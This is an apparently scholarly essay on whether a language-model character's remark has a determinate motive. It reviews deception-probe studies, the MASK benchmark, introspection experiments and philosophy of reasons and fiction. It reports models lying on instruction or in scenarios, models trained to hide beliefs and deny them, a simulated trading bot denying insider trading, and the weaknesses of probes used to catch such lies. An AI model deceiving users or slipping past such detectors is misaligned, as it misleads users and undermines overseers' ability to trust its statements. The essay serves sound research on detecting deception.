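Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. When the model plays a helpful assistant, the character names France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. The character speaks in good faith, and regenerating the reply should give France almost every time. Regenerated replies from a character that makes things up should vary widely in meaning.

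A deceptive character may also repeat the same falsehood, so regeneration alone can't distinguish a deceptive character from a mistaken one. Shanahan and colleagues therefore suggest asking the same question in different contexts, because a deceiver has to adapt to what each listener knows. In their example, a malicious person has prompted a model to play a car dealer who cheats gullible buyers. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. Once the dealer learns this, it would be expected to lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage.

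A researcher can catch the dealer lying by playing both buyers in separate conversations. Suppose the car is nine years old, and the dealer tells buyer A that it is five but tells buyer B the truth. A dealer with the wrong age on file would have told both buyers it was five.

The test has limits. A remark like "I have no stake" leaves little room for variation, whatever the motive behind it. The dealer's motive is also written into the prompt that both conversations share, while the adviser's prefix contains no motive. If the user asks the adviser whether it earns anything from bookings, and the answer is regenerated many times, the adviser might say "no" in most runs and report a hotel commission in the rest. By the standard of Shanahan and colleagues, this variation suggests that the model made up the commission when it was asked, so the confession may not show that the earlier remark was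 a lie.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also compares contexts. It elicits a model's belief outside the test scenario, checks that the model holds it consistently, and compares it with what the model says in the scenario. A false statement that matches the belief is an error, and one that contradicts it may be a lie.

But a new context can also change the belief. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity, and think the instruction is better described as changing its belief than as making it lie. After prompts from MASK, by contrast, telling Gemini it could stop role-playing almost always made it call itself Gemini again.

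### Probes trained on instructed lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported that linear probes could detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They trained one probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They trained another on short role-play scenes in which a character has an incentive to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

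According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the original study reported that its probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. When Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work, they found a mistake in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share caught to 73.2 percent. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would flag about 11 of every 1,000 replies, and at most one of those 11 would be deceptive.

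The probe averages its score over the words of the reply, so it can respond while the character is making the statement. But in these tests the earlier text has usually made the deceit plain already. Smith and colleagues describe one such scenario, in which a model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip and can trade on it, against company policy. If it does, its boss asks whether it had inside information. When the bot denies it, the tip and the trade are already in the earlier text, so a person reading the transcript would know the denial was false.

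Cooney and colleagues also built a probe that works only after the statement. They ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. To train the probe, they had the model answer questions about which country a city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep denying it. Because the follow-up question adds new text, a high score does not show that the model represented the lie when it first answered.

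To test these probes on lies that the prompt didn't ask for, the researchers trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it when asked. One model was trained to believe that the user is a woman. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French with a feminine ending, but denies having any information about the user's gender.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, where 0.5 is chance. The median fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these trained ones for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe. Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained lies, although the threshold missed many of them.

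Another language model that read the written reasoning did better, at 0.82. But the researchers kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning, which they acknowledge favours a detector that reads it. Smith and colleagues raise the same concern about such labels in general. If every lie in a test comes with a stated intention to deceive, a detector may be responding to that statement and would miss a lie without one.

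### False, disobedient or out of character

A probe trained on instructed lies may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Its 8,916 responses came from three open models. For each question, a model gave a true answer as a plain assistant and a false one in character.

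In this form, a probe could succeed by recognising the character's instructions. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character's instructions, so that only the answers differed. In another test, they gave the model a sum and told it to put the result in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer, "(13)", broke this rule, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it.

The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe consistently rated false answers as truer than true ones. Cundy and Gleave trained one of the probes on true and false replies to identical prompts.

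| Probe | Training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | Characters with an incentive to be truthful or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question | Honest and false answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
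| Cundy and Gleave | True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | True and false facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Several probes that performed well at first fell below chance when the instructions were the same. In the bracket test, all four older probes in the table tended to rate the obedient answer as the true one. Von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe to avoid this confusion, so, as they acknowledge, its perfect score there is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the characters is better evidence, although they expect other confusions remain.

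Even a perfect probe of this kind would not reveal a character's motive. The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a plain assistant, even when the character believes it. A flat-earther character who sincerely says the Earth is flat is lying by this definition. The researchers chose this definition for safety, because a false claim can harm a user whatever the motive behind it.

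The definition gives an odd result for the travel adviser. A plain assistant would probably say it earns no commission, so the definition would count "I have no stake in which city you choose" as honest in every continuation and the later confession as the lie. A probe for falsehood would also miss any true remark the adviser made to mislead.

### A lie that forms before its first word

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lies from mistakes inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and examined the tokens between the question and the reply, which only mark whose turn it is. They decoded the activations there into words and found "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the middle and later layers, before the reply had begun.

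They then disabled parts of the network on 200 examples. When they switched off MLPs at these tokens in roughly the first 15 layers, the model often told the truth. Attention brought in the subject of the question at around layer 10 and the request to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The position that produces the first word of the reply drew on the result at around layer 13. These tokens did not play the same role when the model answered truthfully.

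The researchers also looked for individual attention heads that the lies depend on. They used questions that the model got wrong less than 10 percent of the time when answering normally and more than 90 percent of the time when told to lie. With 12 of its 1,024 heads disabled, the model told to lie gave false answers only as often as it made ordinary mistakes. So false answers given on request depend on components that matter little to the model's normal answers to the same questions.

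This is causal evidence, from before the answer's first word, about how a particular false answer arises. But the user asked for a lie, so nobody was deceived, and the reason for lying was in the prompt. Huan and colleagues also count every wrong answer under such an instruction as a lie, including any the model would have got wrong anyway. The extra processing may come from avoiding a known answer, which a model would also have to do to write wrong options for a quiz.

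### Reflex, role or intention

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence. One difficulty is that behaviour can mislead without intent. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

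A model may also make a false statement because it is role-playing. In a MASK scenario, a secret agent has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the agent say that the documents were secure, but it also described his rigid posture and the adrenaline in his veins. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, since it seemed to be writing fiction.

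The text that follows a false answer can also change what the motive for it appears to be. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, says that the correct answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it had done so deliberately to disrupt his plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably not trying to deceive him, because a deceiver would not have admitted this. They suggest it was trying to refuse while still obeying the demand for a letter.

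If the reply had ended after the letter, it would have looked like a lie or a mistake. The explanation came later, and sampling could have produced a different one. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the situation, for example what the model has reason to believe about the user, to see what the behaviour depends on. This test can show whether the wrong letter depends on the threat, and its result is better evidence of the motive than the explanation alone.

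### Asking the character what it meant

The character's later account would be more useful if it drew on the model's earlier activations. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether it does in Anthropic's Claude models. He gave Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote Claude's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually said it was an accident.

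In other runs, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the original sentence, before the forced word. Claude then often said it had intended the word and made up a reason for it. Across 50 random pairs of sentences and words, Claude disowned the word significantly less often when he added the vector slightly past the middle of the network. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other models.

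Adding a vector for the word only at the later question had no similar effect. This suggests that Claude's answer depends partly on its activations before the word, not just on a vector that makes it talk about bread. Lindsey also checked whether Claude could still repeat the original sentence, in case the vector had overwritten it.

He cautions that introspection of this kind is unreliable. In a separate test, he told Claude that he might plant a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, even when he planted it at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never claimed to notice one. He used only one or a few prompts per experiment, and models never encounter planted vectors in training.

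*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a version of the forced-word test that avoids some of this artificiality by using activations the model produced itself. When a prompt leaves the topic open, the model stores an intended topic at the user's tokens before it writes. The researchers replaced the keys and values stored at those tokens with ones from a prompt that named a different topic, such as haggis. The model then tended to classify its own text as inserted by someone else. When the researchers made the stored topic match text they had inserted, the model became less likely to notice the insertion.

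Both experiments show that a model's later claim about its intention can depend on what it represented earlier, but the claims were wrong. Lindsey had written the word "bread", so the planted concept had not caused it, yet Claude accepted the word as its own choice. Lindsey suggests that the model may simply check whether a word fits its earlier activations. From such a check, the adviser could learn that naming Lisbon matched what it was about to say, but not that it had praised the city for money.

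Other work gives more reason to doubt the details of such claims. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it. When they misidentify it, they tend to name common, concrete things such as an apple. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that models detect planted concepts best when they speak as the assistant character they were trained to play. A model's reports about its activations therefore depend partly on the character it is voicing.

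If the adviser later says, "I was friendly only to win your trust", the confession is therefore weak evidence of an earlier motive. The concepts Lindsey tested were single words, and he leaves open whether models can introspect on whole propositions or preferences. He also does not settle how far a model attributes its internal states to the assistant rather than to someone else in the conversation.

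### The missing comparison across continuations

None of these studies compares readings of a motive between continuations of the same prefix where the character turns out sincere and those where the character turns out deceitful. The researchers mostly supplied the motive through an instruction, a scenario or training. The adviser's case needs a prefix that supplies no motive and leads to both kinds of continuation.

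A researcher could begin with several hundred conversations in which a model, without being told to deceive, has an adviser say that it has no stake in the user's choice. She would add the same question about commissions to each, sample 200 continuations, and count those in which the adviser admits it was already being paid when it made the remark.

All 200 continuations of one conversation share the same activations at the remark, so their probe scores there would be identical and comparing them would be pointless. If 30 of the continuations contain a confession, asking "did you lie?" at the end might produce scores of 0.9 after the confessions and 0.1 after the denials. That difference would come from the later text, so it would not show that the adviser had lied in 30 cases and been sincere in the other 170.

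The useful comparison is between conversations. For each prefix $i$, let $s_i$ be the probe's score at the remark and $q_i$ the share of continuations that reveal an earlier deceit. If $s_i$ predicts $q_i$ on new conversations better than the text alone does, the activations contain information about which motive is likely to emerge. Even if the probe accurately predicted a $q_i$ of 0.15 for a prefix, both motives would still be possible.

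The experiment would also need conversations in which a hidden note says whether the adviser earns a commission, to check that the probe can detect a motive. A denial would not prove sincerity, since a deceitful adviser may go on lying. The researcher could measure how often that happens in the conversations with a note.

Finally, she would have to remove the representation of a commission from the activations just before the remark. If this makes the adviser less likely to say "I have no stake", the representation helped cause the remark. If only the later confessions disappear, the representation predicted those confessions but was not the adviser's reason for the remark.

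## Does a settled answer give the character a reason?

Suppose a researcher ran the missing experiment on the travel adviser and it succeeded. Just before the adviser says "I have no stake in which city you choose", the model's activations represent a hotel's commission, and removing that representation makes the remark much less likely. She might conclude that the adviser lied, even in continuations where nobody mentions money again. Her conclusion would rest on an argument with four premises:

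1. When the character made the statement, the model represented a particular answer or aim.
2. That representation helped cause the statement.
3. It stays in force whichever continuation follows.
4. A state of the model that causes a character's words and fits them in content is the character's reason.

It follows that the statement had a determinate reason, contrary to the argument from twenty questions. Experiments on the model can test premises 1 to 3. Premise 4, which links the model to the character, is a claim about what counts as a reason, so measuring activations cannot confirm it.

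### Representing a commission and wanting one

Premise 1 requires more than an active concept. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when a system represents a complete thought, it may believe it, want it to be true or just suppose it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes.

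The adviser's model might therefore represent that this adviser earns a commission and wants to keep it, that the user suspects a commission, or only that travel advisers often earn one. A probe for "commission" could respond to any of these. Chalmers adds that probes work for belief-like attitudes, but that it is not obvious how to extend them to goals.

The best reply is to look at what the state does. According to Chalmers, most theories of what a mental state represents rely on the information it carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. On theories based on use, a system wants an outcome, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. He cites researchers who trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations so that a black piece read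 as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

A researcher could test for an aim in a similar way, by strengthening the supposed aim and checking whether the adviser promotes the hotel in ways that suit each conversation, such as praising the quiet rooms to one user and the low price to another. If the adviser only talks more about commissions, she has found a topic rather than an aim. So premise 1 could be true, but nobody has yet shown it for a motive like the adviser's.

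### Causing a remark that depends on chance

One objection to premise 2 is that the program draws each word at random, so the draw seems to be as much the cause of the word as the representation is. But something can be a cause just by making its effect more likely, and a researcher can say quite precisely what difference the representation made.

To keep the numbers simple, suppose that a single draw decides whether the adviser says it has no stake. The probability is 0.6 when the model represents the commission and 0.2 when the researcher removes that representation. The program picks a number between 0 and 1, and the adviser makes the remark if the number is below the probability. In the runs where the adviser makes the remark, the number lies somewhere between 0 and 0.6. The share of these runs in which it lies above 0.2 is

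$$\frac{0.6 - 0.2}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

In two thirds of these runs, then, the adviser would not have made the remark without the representation, and in the other third it would have. A researcher who had saved the random number could replay the draw to find out which kind of run she had. The draw came before the rest of the text, so the result is the same however the run continues.

### An aim that does not last

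"Stays in force" in premise 3 could mean that the activations at the remark persist or that their influence does. The activations stay the same in every continuation, and the model can still use them when producing later tokens, but their influence may not last. Even if the model represents Lisbon when it writes that the evenings matter most, a chance choice of "light" instead of "warm" a few words later may lead the adviser to recommend Oslo.

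This makes premise 3 false in many cases, but the argument can do without it. A woman who turns down a dinner invitation because she plans to work, and then goes to the cinema, still turned it down because she planned to work. What she did later doesn't change the fact that she had this reason at the time and acted on it. The same holds for the model, so a weaker claim can replace premise 3. Whichever continuation follows, the model represented the answer or aim when it made the remark, and this helped cause the remark.

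Whether an answer explains a remark therefore depends less on how settled the answer is than on whether the model used it in producing the remark. An answer that changes in half of all regenerations can still explain a remark, as "rabbit" helped to explain "like" before the model had written the end of the line. If the model uses a settled answer only later, to name the city, that answer does not explain the earlier remark.

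### Reasons as causes

Premise 4 draws mainly on the American philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". As Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson holds that a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man who turns on a light because he wants it on may also alert a burglar. He has no such reason for alerting the burglar if he neither wants to nor knows that he will.

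Davidson's second claim is that this attitude and belief cause the action. His main argument is that a person can have a reason for doing something but do it for a different reason. The adviser might want both to reassure a nervous user and to earn a commission, and either wish would make "I have no stake" a sensible thing to say. On Davidson's account, the adviser's reason is the wish that caused it to say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* summarises his view as being that reasons explain actions only in so far as they cause them.

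This supports the general idea behind premise 4, but Davidson did not think it was enough for attitudes to cause an action and fit it. In a later paper he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do this. These thoughts unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. His wish and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Speaks points out that Davidson's 1963 paper gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally. To make them sufficient, one would have to add that the attitudes cause the action "in the right way", and it is hard to say what that means.

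Something like the climber's slip could easily happen in a language model. Texts that mention commissions often contain disclaimers, so a representation of a commission might make "I have no stake" more likely through that association alone, whether or not a disclaimer would help sell a room. The representation would then cause the remark and fit its content, which is all premise 4 requires, but the adviser would not have made the remark to earn the commission.

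One repair that Speaks mentions is to require that the action come about according to the agent's plan. The adviser's plan would be to win the user's trust with the disclaimer and then sell her the room. To test this, the researcher could make the disclaimer counterproductive, for instance by having the user say that she never believes advisers who claim to have no stake and prefers those who admit their interests. The adviser should then try something else if the disclaimer comes from a plan, but should give it about as often as before if it comes from an association between words.

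Even a cause that works in an orderly way may not be the agent's own reason. Sandis gives the example of a man who smells fresh bread, walks into the shop and buys a loaf. The smell moved him, but Sandis denies that it was his reason. An advertisement showing beautiful people on a yacht may also lead someone to buy a brand of rum, though his reason is that the rum is supposed to be good. Both examples fit the common definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, where a motivating reason is something the agent takes to favour the action and is guided by. A 2011 philosophy paper with the same main title traces some of the confusion on this point to Davidson, whose account makes it difficult to see where the agent's own reasons belong in an explanation.

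Suppose the user's hint that she was leaning towards Lisbon led the model to mention the evenings. The adviser may still have mentioned them because they are warm, as it says, even though the hint influenced the model as the smell of bread influenced the shopper. A defender of premise 4 would then have to limit it to states that represent what the character considers a reason for the remark.

### The model's aim or the adviser's

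Chalmers proposes applying this kind of explanation to AI systems. He would like researchers to build a "thought logging" system that lists a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the list might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A more ambitious version, "reason logging", would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it. He expects this to take decades.

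Such a log would list the attitudes of the AI system, and premise 4 is about a character. Two different entries could lie behind "I have no stake in which city you choose":

- Goal: the user books the hotel.
- Judgement: this adviser wants the user to book the hotel.

In the second case, the model relates to the adviser as a novelist relates to a character. Either entry could make the adviser offer the disclaimer as part of a plan, so the tests described so far would not distinguish them. The user could test for the difference by asking to speak to another adviser. The new adviser should also push the hotel if the model itself has the goal, but may recommend something else if the model only represents what the first adviser wants.

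Chalmers answers the objection that AI systems have no attitudes because they have no minds by arguing that researchers can use a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70, and we can say so without deciding whether it thinks. This is a reasonable defence of premise 1, but it gives less support to premise 4, because a thermostat doesn't voice a character. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world.

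### Reasons as patterns

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of interpreting something's behaviour "as if it were a rational agent" (quoted in Shanahan 2024, *Simulacra as conscious exotica*). Someone who takes this stance towards the adviser asks which beliefs and desires best predict what it will say and do.

On this view, the character's motive depends on the spread of continuations that regeneration produces. If the adviser is after the commission in 97 of 100 continuations, treating it as greedy predicts its behaviour well, and greed was its motive. If it is sincere in 70 and deceitful in 30, that split is all there is to know about its motive. A researcher who searched the activations to find out whether it was really sincere in this conversation would be making a mistake, because there is no further fact to find.

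The intentional stance has a clear advantage over looking for single states. It explains why an aim that the next random word can erase hardly seems to be an intention, since such an aim doesn't help to predict what the adviser will do. But regenerations from one prefix would be only part of the evidence. An interpreter would also want to know how the adviser behaves with a suspicious user, or when the commission is on the other city.

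Chalmers places Dennett in a broadly behaviourist tradition that has gradually fallen out of favour. One problem with this tradition is that two models can behave alike for very different reasons. Suppose one model counts digits one by one and another has the total ready at the start. Even if their answers always match, the total could explain an early remark only in the second model. Chalmers also notes that theories based on use often fail to single out one interpretation. Someone who accepts the 70–30 spread as the whole truth would see that as a consequence of the theory, not a defect.

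Chalmers suggests that a system that gives no stable answer to a question makes different judgements at different times. On that reading, an adviser that represents Lisbon and then recommends Oslo has changed its mind, so the recommendation is not evidence that it had Oslo in mind when it mentioned the evenings.

### Reasons that belong only to the role

Shanahan and colleagues hold that only the characters a system plays can be said to have beliefs and intentions. They would reject premise 4 because it mistakes a state of the model for an attitude of the character. In their view, the model has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions", and there is no authentic voice behind its roles.

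The cause of an actor's behavior can differ from the character's reason for it. An actor playing Hamlet may weep by thinking of his own dead dog. The memory causes the tears, and they fit Hamlet's grief, but the dog is not Hamlet's reason for weeping.

Some of what is in a performer's mind may still bear on the character. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser, not to an actor who has studied a script. If an improviser decides that the kind neighbour she is playing is really a thief, and has the neighbour glance at the silver, that decision seems much more relevant to the neighbour than a dead dog is to Hamlet. The role-play account gives no way to tell when a performer's decision makes something true of the character.

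The account also becomes less plausible as the system gains the power to act. In 2024, Shanahan wrote that when a conversational agent makes plans for a user and carries them out, by sending emails or buying things, playing the part differs little from doing the real thing. An adviser that actually books the room may therefore intend to book it, in something close to the ordinary sense. But Shanahan denied that such an agent's goals reflect any needs or desires of its own, including a desire to help. By his account, the adviser could almost literally intend to book the room while its greed remained part of the role. Shanahan and colleagues had also allowed that further training might start to break down their distinction between system and character.

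### Truth in fiction

If reasons belong to the character, we need an account of what is true of a character. The philosopher David Lewis gave an influential one in *Truth in fiction* (1978). He proposed that many sentences about characters have an unspoken "in such-and-such fiction" in front of them. His account considers the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. Something is true in the story if it holds in the ones that differ least from our own world, or from the world as the story's original community believed it to be. For example, a hero has two kidneys even if the story never mentions them.

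Applying this to the adviser requires deciding which text counts as the story. If the story is only the prefix, nothing in it suggests a commission, so in the nearest worlds the adviser probably has none and the remark is honest. If the story is the whole conversation, including a later confession, the confession settles what was true when the adviser made the remark. People rarely invent confessions of this kind, so in the nearest worlds the adviser was already earning a commission at that point.

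However, the confession isn't automatically true, because it is only another thing the adviser says. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, an old one-eyed stockman who boasts of being the best at everything. In the story the song tells, Dave is lying. An adviser's confession could be false in the same way.

In the song, the singer pretends to be Dave, who is pretending to tell the truth. Lewis could not explain how this differs from pretending to be Dave, who really is telling the truth, since the words are identical. The adviser's words are also identical whether the model is writing a sincere adviser or one that is only pretending to be sincere. With a human singer, one might tell the two cases apart by what he has in mind. If the same is true of the model, its activations are relevant to the fiction after all.

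Lewis also considered stories that contradict themselves. Suppose a hidden note at the start of the conversation records that the adviser earns no commission, and the adviser later confesses to one. Lewis would divide the text into consistent parts and see what is true in each. He once counted a claim as true in the story only if it was true in every part, which would leave open whether the adviser earned a commission. By 1983 he preferred to count a claim as true if it was true in at least one part. It would then be true in the story that the adviser earned a commission, and true that the adviser didn't, but not true that the adviser both did and didn't. The later line doesn't simply cancel the earlier one under either method. García-Carpintero, among others, still defends Lewis's general approach, arguing in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that it withstands the usual objections if developed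 as the postscripts suggest.

### The novelist and the con man

The clearest counterexample to premise 4 is a plan that an author drops. A novelist publishes a book in instalments. In the first, a neighbour brings soup to a widow and glances at her silver. The novelist included the glance because he plans to reveal the neighbour as a thief. Later he changes his mind, and in the finished book the neighbour is lonely and kind.

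The novelist's plan explains why he wrote that the neighbour looked at the silver, but not why she looked. The plan existed when he wrote the first instalment, it caused him to include the glance, and its content fits the glance. If such a state were always the character's reason, the neighbour would have looked at the silver because she wanted to steal it, which readers of the finished book would rightly deny.

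The *Star Wars* films provide a real case in which later text had a similar effect. *The Matter of Serial Fiction* (Tillman 2014) recounts that in the first film, released in 1977, Obi-Wan Kenobi tells Luke Skywalker that Darth Vader betrayed and murdered Luke's father. In the 1980 sequel, Vader turns out to be Luke's father, so viewers of both films will think that Obi-Wan misled Luke. But Tillman notes that Vader was not yet Luke's father even in early drafts of the sequel. According to Contingent Magazine, the films' creator, George Lucas, had no single master plan and worked out much of the background retroactively. If Lucas did not have this twist in mind in 1977, the sequel made Obi-Wan's line misleading even though Lucas had no hidden intention when he wrote it.

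Philosophers disagree about how to describe this. *The Matter of Serial Fiction* proposes that a fiction can change over time, much as a person does, so that what is true in it changes too. It also considers the reply that later events can affect what a story's content was all along. *Serial Fiction, The End?* argues that such examples give no good reason to make truth in fiction depend on context or point of view. If fictions change, the adviser's remark was honest at first and became a lie when the adviser confessed. If later events affect earlier content, the remark was a lie from the start, but only in the version of the conversation where the adviser confesses. Either way, the remark had no determinate reason in the relevant sense, because the facts up to that moment did not fix one.

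A defender of premise 4 can answer with a different example. A con man visits a widow, intending to rob her, and says, "I only came to bring you some soup." Over the next hour he loses his nerve, and from then on he treats her kindly. He still lied when he arrived. The intention to rob her was his own, and she relied on what he told her.

The adviser resembles the con man in that a real person may act on what it says. If the model itself has the goal of selling the room, and would pursue it through a second adviser, then the model is also more like the con man than the novelist. It is more like the novelist if it only represents what this adviser wants, in which case later text may revise the adviser's motive. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible when the model and the character have the same aim.

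### Four cases

The adviser's remark that "the evenings matter most" is a convenient test because it suits both cities. The table lists four possible states of the model at that remark and shows which city, if any, the adviser was leading up to in each.

| State of the model at the remark | Reasons as causes | Reasons as patterns | Role play | Truth in fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It represents Lisbon, and every continuation recommends Lisbon | Lisbon, if this caused the remark in the right way | Lisbon | Lisbon, since every likely adviser favours it | Lisbon in every finished conversation |
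| It represents neither city | No city, though the remark may have another reason | Lisbon if nearly all continuations recommend it, otherwise only the spread | No one city, if advisers who favour either remain possible | Whichever the finished conversation supports |
| It represents Lisbon, but a chance word leads to Oslo | Lisbon, if this caused the remark in the right way | Mostly Lisbon, if Oslo is rare | Not fixed, since an adviser who favours Oslo was possible | Oslo in this conversation, Lisbon in others |
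| It represents both cities | The one that shaped the remark, or both | The spread between them | Not fixed | Whichever the finished conversation supports |

When the model represents Lisbon and always recommends it, all four views can agree that the city is Lisbon, but they still disagree about why. Davidson's account requires the representation of Lisbon to have caused the remark, while Lewis's requires only that the finished conversations support it. Shanahan and colleagues would add that the reason belongs to the adviser, not the model.

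If the model represents neither city, then on the causal view neither Lisbon nor Oslo was the reason for the remark. The adviser may simply have been responding to the user's liking for quiet evenings. But if the adviser explains later in the finished conversation that it had Lisbon in mind all along, the fiction view allows this to be true of the adviser, even though no activation corresponded to it.

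The views differ most when a chance word overturns the settled answer. Suppose the model had settled on Lisbon, but the adviser recommends Oslo and adds, "That's why I brought up the evenings. It stays light so late." On the causal view this explanation is false, because settling on Lisbon led the model to produce the remark about evenings. On the fiction view it is probably true, and Lisbon is like the plan the novelist abandoned. On the intentional stance, the Oslo conversation is an exception to a pattern that otherwise favours Lisbon.

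If the model represents both cities, as Claude represented two possible rhymes at a line break, a researcher has to find out what each one contributed. Suppose the remark has a probability of 0.6 normally, 0.3 when she suppresses Lisbon and 0.5 when she suppresses Oslo. Both then helped cause the remark, Lisbon more than Oslo. The adviser's reason is still determinate, but it is mixed, like that of somebody who wears a hat against both sun and rain. The argument from early commitment would still succeed, but it would not establish which city the adviser favoured.

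### What the shared prefix can settle

All continuations of a remark share the same earlier text, activations and random draws, and the same surroundings. Chalmers notes that, according to the most popular theories, what a mental state represents depends partly on the environment. For example, the word "water" would refer to something else on a planet where a different liquid filled the seas. Whether the model's state represents a particular hotel's commission may also depend on whether that hotel exists. But the hotel's existence doesn't vary between continuations, so it can't make the state represent the commission in one and not in another.

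If reasons are internal states of this kind, they cannot differ between continuations. When the adviser gives one reason for its remark in one continuation and a different one in another, at least one of those accounts is false. The adviser's dispositions when it makes the remark cannot differ either, since the trained network and the prefix determine them. So the causal view and the intentional stance agree that the reason is the same in every continuation, provided that the interpreter considers everything the adviser might have gone on to say and not just the conversation that took place.

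We should expect some false reports. Davidson thought people usually know their reasons without looking for evidence, though they are occasionally wrong. A character's account of its reasons deserves less trust than a person's, because Claude accepted a forced word as its own choice when a researcher had planted the concept beforehand.

If later text helps determine the character's reason, that reason can differ between continuations even when the activations at the remark are the same. A probe at the remark cannot detect the difference, because its score does not depend on the text that follows. Conflicting explanations from the adviser would not prove that the reasons differ, because on the causal view some of those explanations are false.

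The choice between these views therefore depends partly on why someone is asking. A reader who wants to understand the adviser as a character in a saved conversation can consider the whole text, as she would with a novel. A user deciding whether to trust the adviser has only what exists so far. If she books the hotel right after "I have no stake" and closes the window, no later text will settle the adviser's motive, so if the remark was a lie, something already in place must have made it one.
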